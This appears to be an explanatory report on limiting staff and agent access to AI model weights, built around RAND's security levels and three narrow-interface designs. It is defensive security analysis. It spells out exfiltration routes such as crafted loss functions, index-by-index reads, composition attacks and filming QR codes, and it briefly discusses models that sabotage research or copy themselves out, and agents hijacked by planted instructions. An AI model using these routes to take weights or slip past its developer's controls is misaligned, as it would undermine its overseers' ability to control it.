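# Limiting access to AI model weights through narrow interfaces: the recommendations, their adoption and the evidence

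## Model weights and the people and systems that handle them

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, converts text into lists of numbers and multiplies them through many layers of large matrices to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the entries in those matrices. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve its predictions. The software that does the multiplying is small compared with the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows roughly how the layers fit together can run the model without the company that made it.

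Security specialists advise AI developers to reduce the number of people and systems that can read a model's weights, and to have everyone else work through narrow interfaces that let them run, train or study the model but make it hard to copy. The best-known version of this advice is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. It covers only models whose weights developers keep private. RAND noted that guarding particular copies achieves nothing once a company has published the weights.

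### How large the files are

During training, a developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to disk. Checkpoints let a run resume after a hardware failure and let researchers compare the model at different stages. Every fine-tuned variant (a version trained further on new data) adds more checkpoints, so a company usually holds many copies of what the public thinks of as one model.

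A checkpoint's size is its number of weights, also called parameters, times the number of bits used to store each one. One trillion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 2 terabytes (TB). Engineers often round the weights to about 4 bits, which is called quantisation, so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. At 4 bits, the same trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes (GB).

Published models come close to this. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) puts the 4-bit checkpoint of Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at about 595 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter. The model card *Kimi K3* lists its successor at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gave the download as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of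 OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, at 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, also roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. These figures exceed 4 bits because the rounding formats need shared scaling factors and engineers tend to leave some parts of a model at higher precision.

Files of this size are awkward but far from impossible to steal. A data-centre link running at 10 gigabits per second carries 2 TB in about 27 minutes. A home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second would take about nine days, or a little over two days for the 500 GB version. Either version fits on a pocket-sized drive.

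A thief may also not need the whole file. Lee and colleagues removed half the weights in the sub-networks that make up most of Kimi-K2.5, rounded the rest to 4 bits, and kept 96% of the model's average accuracy on six standard tests. Those tests are mostly multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic, so the loss on harder work may well be greater. Still, defenders who base their reasoning on file size should use the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

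### An ordinary research task

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether extra training on chemistry papers makes a model better at planning syntheses. She logs in to a cluster that can access the company's stored checkpoints and runs a script that loads one into the memory of the AI chips. The script runs the papers through the model (the forward pass), sends error signals back through the layers to work out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and applies the changes. It then saves the new weights to disk.

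For any of this to work, her account needs permission to read the checkpoint, and a computer that lets a program read a file can't predict what the program will do with the contents. One more line in the same script could save a second copy under another name or send it to a machine elsewhere. The ability to read the weights themselves, and so to copy them, is called raw weight access. Moving them out of the developer's systems without permission is called exfiltration. Other controls may still catch the copy, since a firewall can block the transfer and a log can record it. But her legitimate job also ends by writing a file as large as the model, so a large write alone is weak evidence of misuse.

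Copies made for convenience add to the problem. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Nevo, whose RAND team wrote the report, whether the leading companies already kept all copies in one controlled system. Nevo replied that, as far as he could tell, they were working towards it but had not fully done it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to scale this back.

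In a chat service, the user types text, the company's servers run the model, and text comes back. The user cannot open the weights file or run code on the machines that hold it. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, or roughly one part in 300 million of a 2 TB checkpoint. Nevo pointed out that in this sense the public already has access to the weights of the leading models, through a very limited interface. The advice to developers is to give their own staff a similar interface, with enough added freedom to do research.

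### Who and what touches the weights

RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. People and programs handle the weights in every setting, but for different purposes.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, spreads the weights over thousands of chips, and engineers work on those machines to keep the run going. Fine-tuning teams load finished checkpoints and write new ones. Evaluators measure what a model can do and mostly need only its answers. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its outputs, which can mean reading large parts of the weights directly. Serving, the work of answering users' requests, puts copies of the weights on every machine that runs the model,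 and infrastructure staff maintain those machines. Where a developer rents its computing, the cloud company's employees maintain the hardware.

In August 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously, and he accepted that in some sense their jobs required it. He named no company and gave the figure as a general impression. He listed these people as model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, which matches the kinds of work that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as needing direct weight access: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and interpretability. The case for narrow interfaces depends on the fact that, in most of this work, the software has to read the weights but the person giving the instructions seldom does.

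An insider is anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it. For security purposes, anyone whose account an outsider could take over is also an insider. Nevo thought companies picture the threat too crudely, as a stranger offering millions in a dark alley. He said competent recruiters build a story around what the employee already believes, such as that AI should be open to everyone or that the public deserves to know what a model can do. Others threaten an employee's family.

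He also used a calculation to show why the number of people matters. If a company is 98% sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The result depends heavily on the 98%, which is a guess. At 99.9%, the chance of no leak rises to 95%. But with 300 people at 99.9%, it falls to 74%, so even a very trustworthy workforce is a real risk at the head counts Nevo reported.

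AI agents can now have access to model weights too. A coding agent that a researcher starts from a terminal normally runs under the researcher's account, so it can open whatever the researcher can. It can cause a leak without any ill intent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, warns that internal coding assistants with broad access may pass restricted information to staff who have no right to it. An attacker might also take control of an agent by planting instructions in material that it reads.

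A model might also act against its developer's wishes on its own. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that companies should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, one that security teams have no experience with. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Its 2026 draft standard classifies models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider, but the first version contains no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues reason that defences against hostile states already provide much of the protection needed. That seems right for network limits and signed code, but less clear for vetting and interviews, which have no direct equivalent for a model.

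### Why weights come first

A developer has other things worth stealing, such as its training methods, source code and data. RAND prioritized protecting the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of building the model, and because such large files are easier to guard than ideas or code.

RAND cited estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who stole the weights of a model the size of Kimi-K2.5 would need to keep all 595 GB in fast memory, which takes one large server rather than a data centre.

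The developer can't see what users of a stolen copy ask or cut them off, and a little fine-tuning removes the refusals trained into the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could redistribute the stripped version at scale. A stolen model goes out of date within months, and Nevo conceded that this matters for economic competition, though he thought a theft might still be worth years of advantage. He did not concede it for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

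The argument from size is that a defender can more realistically protect weights than a model's architecture or training data. The architecture, the plan of a model's layers, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights are a set of files in known places, and RAND judged that most uses do not require flexible read access to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conclude that weights are easier to protect than the techniques they study, which turn up in code, documents, chat messages and casual conversation. Workshop participants told them that some of the most valuable techniques could leak through an overheard phone call.

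Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a training method can be worth more than any single model, because a capable rival can reuse it in every later generation. Weights still take priority for protection, partly because they are the asset a company has the best chance of protecting. But they are hard to secure, since the same files have to be online at all hours to answer customers.

### Attackers and security levels

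The protection that model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
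| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

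Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The scale covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND remarked that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 is also the first level to include narrow interfaces. RAND put insiders and criminal gangs in one class because stopping either takes a similar investment, but acknowledged that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore be well defended against SL3-level outside hackers and still be exposed to its own staff. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas for SL5 RAND asks only that one could plausibly claim so. RAND meant the levels as a yardstick for security teams, not as a complete standard or compliance regime, so a company that places itself on the scale has considerable room for interpretation.

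Two questions follow for the developers of closed models: whether they have reduced the number of people, machines and agents that can read the weights, and whether doing so protects the weights from a person or agent trying to steal them. A company can move every researcher behind a gateway and still lose the model through a flaw in the gateway or an old checkpoint that someone forgot to delete.

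## The RAND expert study and its advice on who may reach the weights

The advice to reduce raw weight access rests largely on one study, in which RAND asked security and AI specialists how a thief could steal a model's weights and what would stop the theft. RAND counted about 40 distinct ways to steal weights in its 2023 interim report and 38 in its final report, published in May 2024.

Nevo discussed the interim report in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He said the models of the day did not worry him, but he was worried about those of a few years later, which he thought companies were not on track to protect from the people who would want them. Jason Clinton, then security chief at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told VentureBeat that guarding Claude's weights took up almost half his time. He also wanted Anthropic's researchers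 to feel that his team was helping them make progress. In the final report, RAND thanked Clinton among the experts it consulted, so the advice came partly from people who would have to carry it out.

### How RAND turned opinions into security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior information security staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), and six were other senior staff at such companies. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies. Only two specialised in insider threats, although much of the advice on who may reach the weights is about insiders. The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, and RAND does not explain the difference.

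RAND first compiled the list of 38 attacks. It kept an attack if it could find a documented real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The attacks range from stealing passwords and exploiting software flaws to bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the building.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack in a single operation, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person.

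RAND first placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack in question. Bribery scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for the class that contains crime syndicates and insiders, so defences against bribed employees start at SL3. Planting an agent in a job at the company scored 1 for every class below state hacking groups and 3 for those groups, so defences against planted staff start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation, partly to add backup defences in case some failed.

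The scores look more exact than they are. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND described the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and it discarded estimates that known cases contradicted.

### The priority list

From this material RAND (2024) drew up eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies:

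- Write a security plan that covers the full range of people who might steal the weights.
- Move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with access controls.
- Reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights.
- Harden the interfaces through which people use the models, so that the weights are difficult to copy out.
- Set up insider-threat programmes.
- Build several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.
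- Hire skilled outside teams to attack the company's systems as a real adversary would (red-teaming).
- Adopt confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted to everything outside a protected area of the chip.

RAND called these measures critical and said that frontier AI companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively, though a company could have adopted half of them and still fit that description. It thought most of them were feasible within about a year if companies made them a priority. RAND considered confidential computing harder than the rest, and wrote that the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

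The statement about adoption is also hard to check. RAND published no company-by-company evidence, and the interview questions printed in the report cover threats and worthwhile defences, not what the interviewee's employer had in place. RAND was probably well informed, though, since its interviewees included 14 current employees of frontier companies.

Centralising the copies comes before most of the other measures because a company can't control access to a copy it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND would let researchers copy weights to other servers on the internal network if the copies meet the same rules and the company either blocks or searches for copies that don't. At SL3, the weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, and employees can no longer make copies on their own initiative.

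An insider-threat programme at SL3 means background checks for every employee, extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights, and training staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cited a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest, which is a good reason to make reporting easy. The figure also suggests that in most cases colleagues noticed nothing, or nothing that was recorded, so a company also needs limits that don't depend on colleagues' suspicion.

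RAND wanted outside red-teamers to have the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. They need to start with a researcher's access to learn what a dishonest researcher could take, because starting from the public internet shows only whether a stranger could get in.

### How the access rule tightens

| Level | Who may reach the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | The system logs which account accessed the weights and when |
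| SL2 | The full relevant development team | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; staff confirm their identity with a hardware security key |
| SL3 | At most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | No direct reading outside the isolated network; no standing access; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | No new head counts | All outside connections pass through specialised hardware; stricter vetting for people with direct access |
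| SL5 | No new head counts | Nobody works with the system alone; outside connections to the isolated network serve only critical production needs |

The biggest change is between SL2 and SL3. An SL2 company decides who belongs to the development team, logs what they do and trusts them with the weight files. At SL3, the first level at which insiders count as attackers, even an authorised user may not read the weights directly. Staff instead use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, a server that limits how much data comes out, or an isolated network.

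SL3 bans direct reading of the weights except on the isolated network, where people may run any code on them and see unlimited output but can't carry storage devices in or out. So in practice the rule forbids reading the weights wherever someone could take a copy out.

RAND recommends a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 staff may run arbitrary code under an output limit, up to 50 may work on the isolated network, and up to 20 may have the ability to copy the weights. Each full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. A dishonest member of the group of 20 should therefore not be able to order a copy alone.

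RAND did not explain how it chose the caps of 100, 50 and 20. In the same benchmark, it suggested 50 accounts as an example for the output-limited server, half the cap of 100. It also didn't say whether the groups may overlap, so the total could be from 100 to 170 people. Because the caps are absolute numbers, they are much tighter for a large company. A cap of 100 would have covered about a third of Anthropic's roughly 300 employees when Clinton spoke to VentureBeat, but it covers only 2% of a company with 5,000 staff.

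The caps also cover only people, so a company that kept to 100 authorised people could still have thousands of AI agents acting with their permissions.

Two further SL3 rules protect the gateway itself. The first is multiparty authorisation, which requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. Without this rule, one engineer could quietly edit the gateway's software to make it release the weights. RAND stressed that there must be no way to bypass the rule, such as a "force submit" option or a route to the files that skips the normal tools. At SL4, changes to the interface code must also wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

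The second rule is that nobody has persistent access. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, so people don't keep their access after they leave a project. Engineers view sensitive code through a web page instead of keeping it on their own machines. RAND also required security staff to review sensitive actions before they go ahead, and accepted that this might cause significant delay.

Above SL3, RAND relied on hardware, isolation and vetting rather than a lower limit on the number of people with access. For people with direct access at SL4, it recommended a programme like the one the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, it recommended that no one interact with the system without another authorised person present. RAND judged SL5 unachievable at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

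### The dispute over how many people

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND replied that more constrained and secure interfaces can ease much of the trade-off between security and productivity.

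If each person has a 99.9% chance of not leaking the weights, Nevo's leak calculation, applied to these numbers, gives a 98% chance of no leak with 20 people and 84% with the 170 that RAND's caps could allow. If each person's chance is only 99%, the figures fall to 82% and 18%. The strict experts have a strong case if anyone with access can leak the whole file.

RAND's answer removes most people from that calculation. A researcher who can extract only a small fraction of the file each month can't leak the model alone, however dishonest they are. The calculation should count only people who can make a full copy and anyone who finds a way through the gateway. RAND's caps fit this reasoning, since they limit the group that can make copies to the low tens but let far more people do research. RAND said it looked for reasonable compromises where expert feedback conflicted, and the caps seem to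 be one. But if researchers can defeat the interfaces' output limit, 100 or more people could each take the weights.

The experts were just as divided on output limits, which are the reason RAND would allow 100 people access. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and certain to severely harm legitimate use. If the second group is right, that would undermine RAND's answer to the dispute over how many people should have access.

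The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they wanted the benchmark slightly higher or lower, or a few measures changed. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures at these levels were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

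The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. The inclusion of narrow interfaces in the SL3 benchmark means that they broadly accepted these interfaces as part of a good system, but it doesn't mean they thought interfaces would stop more thefts than, say, prompt software updates.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly on the importance of modern, well-run security infrastructure, without which a company can't monitor its systems or enforce other rules. They also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. They were nearly as united in seeing insiders as a significant risk, but their scores for bribery, extortion and similar attacks varied widely, so they disagreed about how easily an outsider could recruit an insider.

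### What expert opinion can establish

RAND had good reasons to ask experts. Companies don't publish their defences, and many of the national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public cases would understate the threat. People who have run or investigated such attacks know things that no public dataset contains, and company staff know which measures their colleagues would tolerate.

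However, the study did not measure outcomes. RAND did not compare companies that had cut access with companies that hadn't, or test whether someone with SL3 access could get the weights out. It used considered judgement to match each level to the attackers it should stop, and expected the levels to need correction over time.

The method also makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence. RAND asked some interviewees to comment on controversial ideas that earlier ones had raised, and later showed experts its draft scores. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it meant the opinions were no longer independent, and it may have produced some of the agreement. RAND didn't publish how many experts took each side of a dispute either. "Some" experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, but "some" could mean two experts or fifteen.

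The participants also had interests that could bias their advice in different directions. Company employees may exaggerate how much a restriction would slow research, since they would have to live with it. Security specialists may overrate the threats they make their living from. Co-author Dan Lahav is chief executive of an AI security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the final report lists his affiliation as Pattern Labs. These interests don't show that the advice is wrong, and RAND had two peer reviewers, one from outside the organisation. The recommendations are best read as what a well-informed group would try first.

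RAND also left open whether a particular model needs this protection. Some people outside the study doubted that the protection was worth the trouble. William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was already too late to worry about leaks, because open models were catching up and the knowledge of how to train them was widespread. His argument is weaker for a model well ahead of the open ones, which was the case Nevo had in mind.

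### The later study of algorithmic insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and followed up with interviews. They listed 44 attacks, most carried over from the weights report. The six new ones include drawing out information in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and learning secrets from former employees.

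Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to make the calibration more systematic. Experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The team combined the answers into two five-point scores and subtracted one score from the other to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The arithmetic makes the reasoning easier to follow, but both scores are still based on opinion, so a small gap means only that the experts thought the defence adequate.

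The new levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the old ones. To protect an insight, a company must first protect the models that use it, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Restricting access to the weights therefore also protects some algorithmic secrets. A company may still choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights, such as SL4 and ISL2, if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

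Narrow interfaces protect insights much less well than weights, because a researcher can train a model through a gateway without copying it but has to learn a training technique to use it. The 2026 report therefore relies on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have the complete picture and keeping it in as few places as possible. This hinders collaboration more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be greater for insights than for weights. Participants considered human spying the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

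In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower levels match industry best practices that most frontier AI developers "might already be implementing". This is more favourable than the 2024 statement that companies had not comprehensively implemented the priority measures, but the two are compatible. The remark fits ISL1 and ISL2, which consist mostly of basic security hygiene. The corresponding levels for weights give the full development team access, so a company could match the description without having moved any researchers behind a narrow interface.

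## Three designs for working with weights without being able to copy them

At SL3, even authorised staff may not read the weight files outside an isolated network, so they need another way to do their work. An appendix to RAND's 2024 report sketches three designs, labelled A, B and C, under the heading "Permitted Interfaces". Every interface to any copy of the weights must use at least one of these designs, or another that the company's security team considers strong enough.

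| Interface | What a researcher may run | What may leave | Work it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only functions that the security team has certified | Whatever those functions return | Serving users, reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | New kinds of experiment need new functions and new reviews |
| B | Any code | A small, fixed amount of data | Experiments that individual researchers change from day to day | Researchers have to ration their output |
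| C | Any code | Nothing digital | Work that needs to see large parts of the weights | Separate rooms and equipment, and searches at the door |

RAND pointed out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fit none of the three designs because they give the user all the weights. Researchers would have to replace or rebuild those tools to adopt any of the designs.

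### Interface A: certified functions

The simplest certified function takes in text and returns tokens, as in a chat service. RAND would also let it return logits, the scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it picks one.

Far more data can leave if the function returns logits. SL3 also limits how fast one account can query the model, and RAND wrote that even at 100 tokens a second, extracting all the weights would likely take months. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so 100 tokens a second is about 210 bytes a second, and 1 TB would take about 150 years. If the function also returns logits at 2 bytes each, each token adds 262 KB, and 1 TB could leave in under 11 hours. These rates are upper limits, since an ordinary user can't make the service output its weights. But an attacker who had tampered with the code behind the function could extract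 data more than 100,000 times faster with logits than with tokens alone.

Training needs two functions. To fine-tune a model on chemistry papers, for example, a researcher converts the text into embedding vectors, the lists of numbers on which a model operates, and sends them to the first function, which runs the forward pass on the server and returns the final layer's outputs. On her own machine, she compares these outputs with the right answers to calculate the loss, a measure of the model's error, and the gradients, which describe how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. She sends the gradients to the second function, which runs the backward pass and returns the gradients for her inputs. The server must also use the gradients to adjust the weights, a step RAND left out of its description. The weights never leave the server. At least one commercial service, Tinker, now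 lets customers train models through a few remote calls.

The arrangement has a weakness that RAND did not discuss. If the model's vectors have 7,000 entries of 2 bytes each, a plausible size for a model with a trillion weights, the two functions together return 28 KB for every token of training text, and a run over 36 million tokens sends out 1 TB. RAND put no output limit on interface A at SL3, and a limit would be hard to set when honest training sends out more data than a theft would. The security of interface A therefore depends on the functions revealing little about the weights, and published attacks have recovered parts of a model from its outputs. The table that turns tokens into vectors is also part of the weights, so a researcher who converts the text on her own machine already holds nearly 2 GB of them.

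### How a function that copies nothing can still leak the weights

RAND warned that a function can be unsafe even if it never copies the weights. Its first example is code that returns a single weight by its index, or position in the file. A researcher might want this to check a calculation, and one call reveals almost nothing. But a program can call the function for every index in turn. Reading a trillion weights this way would take about 32 years at 1,000 calls a second, but less than 12 days at a million. A reviewer therefore has to consider how many calls people can make, as well as what each call returns.

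RAND's second example is a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss. This would let researchers use the new loss functions they often invent, but it could also expose the weights. Standard training recipes often add a penalty for large weights, so the code that calculates the loss may be able to read the weights. A dishonest researcher could then write a "loss" that ignores the model's predictions and returns weight number 5,000,000. A loss is usually a 32-bit number, so each call could return eight weights rounded to 4 bits.

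RAND didn't say whether its warning also covers a loss function that uses only the model's outputs. If it does, interface A has the same problem, because its forward function returns all the final-layer results, which reveal at least as much as any single number calculated from them.

Outputs alone can be enough to recover weights in simple cases. A single layer multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give *y = Wx*. If *x* is 1 in its third position and 0 everywhere else, *y* is the third column of *W*. For a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix, 7,000 such inputs recover all 49 million weights. This is much harder with a whole model, because the signal passes through many layers with other operations in between. But RAND's forward function accepts vectors instead of text, so an attacker can choose inputs more freely than a chat user can.

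The same problem arises on the chip. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the multiplying, runs a model as a long sequence of small operations. One might move a block of weights into working memory, and another might write working memory to the output. A reviewer could approve each of them separately and still allow a theft, because together they output the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and wrote in March 2026 that current confidential computing hardware has no way to prevent it. They suggested two remedies. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or the company could allow only large combined operations that its engineers have checked as a whole. The second remedy doesn't depend on the chip maker, but it makes the company's software more complicated.

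### Interface B: any code, little output

Interface B limits how much data can leave the server that holds the weights, so the company no longer has to judge each piece of code. RAND gave the example of a yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights. The server has one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. A newly trained checkpoint stays on the server, so it doesn't count against the limit.

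RAND reasoned that individual researchers need a lot of flexibility but can't read more than about 100 bits a second. That reading speed is about right, since 250 words a minute is some 25 characters a second, or 200 bits as plain text and fewer after compression. The cap of 400 KB an hour is looser, at 889 bits a second. It adds up to 3.5 GB a year, which is within the 1% guideline for any model larger than 350 GB.

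RAND's other figures don't fit the guideline. It suggested giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. A connection limited to 400 KB an hour would take more than three months to deliver 1 GB. One researcher's quota adds up to 12 GB a year, which is more than 1% of a 1 TB model, and 50 researchers' quotas add up to 600 GB a year.

A thief would not need the whole terabyte either. RAND advised companies to assume that an attacker will copy only 4 bits of each weight, which cuts a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits to 250 GB. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's sub-networks for each token. RAND thought that even a portion of such a model, such as 25%, might have dangerous capabilities. Because attackers will probably find other ways to copy less data, it recommended treating the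 model as at most a tenth of its actual size, or at most 100 GB in this case.

| Limit on a 1 TB model | Output per year | Time to take 250 GB (4-bit copy) | Time to take 100 GB (RAND's margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the full size per year | 10 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 29 years |
| One quota of 1 GB per month | 12 GB | 21 years | 8 years |
| 50 quotas of 1 GB per month | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |

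RAND argued that such a theft would take long enough to be less feasible or useful, even if several researchers spent their full quotas on it. That is true for one or a few researchers, but not for all 50 accounts. An attacker is unlikely to bribe 50 employees, but one who took over the system that issues the accounts would not need to. A company could solve this by capping the total, as RAND's guideline recommends. If it applied the 1% to the reduced size of 100 GB, 50 researchers would share 1 GB a year, or about 55 KB each per day. That is enough for some 9,000 words of text but not for many charts.

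RAND didn't say why its experts disagreed so sharply about the cost and effectiveness of output limits, but this arithmetic helps explain it. A researcher who runs an evaluation and reads a page of scores would barely notice the limit. An interpretability researcher saving the model's internal vectors would use up 1 GB after about 71,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, even if she recorded only one layer. She could analyze the vectors on the server and export only the results, but someone would have to build the tools for that. Whether a limit is strict enough to be effective depends on how small a useful stolen copy can be, which nobody knows yet. RAND thought 1% of the weights might be worthless to a thief, but noted that this could change and that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

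A company that adopts interface B also has to protect the limiter from the researchers' code, which may be hostile and runs on the same server as the weights. The safest place for the limiter is on a separate machine that the code can't reach.

### Interface C: an isolated room

Interface C is the isolated network, the only place where SL3 lets engineers read the weights directly. The company cuts it off from other networks, disables USB, Bluetooth and other external connections, and ensures that nobody carries electronic devices in or out of the room. RAND considered this promising for the work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive than the alternatives and harder to scale.

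The design assumes that people can't carry out much data without a device, which is a safe assumption for paper and memory. A printed page holds about 3 KB, so a 250 GB copy of a model would fill more than 80 million pages. Small cameras are a greater risk, because a program could display the data as QR codes for someone to film. The largest standard QR code holds just under 3 KB, so at 30 codes a second, capturing 250 GB would take about a month of continuous recording, or less with a denser pattern. RAND warned that it may become harder over time to ensure that people aren't carrying digital technology.

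An isolated network also needs enough AI chips for the research. A few servers are enough to examine a finished model, but testing a new training method may need a large part of a data centre. If the company wants to use a new model produced inside the network elsewhere, the model must go through the procedure for authorised copies.

### Hardware limits at SL4

At SL4, where the attackers are state hacking groups, RAND no longer trusted software or general-purpose computers to protect the critical points. It recommended keeping the weights only in physically isolated "protected setups", which can be as small as one server or as large as a whole data centre. The company would remove or disable microphones, speakers, Wi-Fi parts and unused ports, and route all outside communication through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. This hardware would support only a simple interface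 for querying the model and, if necessary, training it.

The output limit is now also enforced physically, for example with low-bandwidth cables. It applies to every connection, including the public service, whereas at SL3 it applied only to interface B. RAND suggested capping total output per year at some portion of the size of the weights, such as 5%, and said that setting the threshold accurately would need more research.

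For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or about 260 words a second. If the protected setup is a whole data centre, all its users share that allowance, which is far too little for a popular chat service. If each server is its own protected setup, every server gets 260 words a second. That is more workable, but an attacker who controlled five servers could collect a complete 4-bit copy within a year. RAND didn't say whether the cap applies to each setup or to all of them together.

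The cap also rules out the two training functions in interface A, at least for researchers outside the protected setup. At 28 KB per token, 50 GB a year would cover fewer than 2 million tokens. The company would have to calculate the loss inside the setup instead, which brings back the risk that the code calculating it can read the weights. It could offer a fixed menu of loss functions, but this would limit some research.

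RAND also wanted companies to test the isolation continually. Software inside the setup would try to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, and a team with access to the server would look for other ways to get data out. The last major SL4 measure is confidential computing, under three conditions. The protected area of the chip must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated there and never leave it, and the chip must run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

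### Full isolation or a hardware security module at SL5

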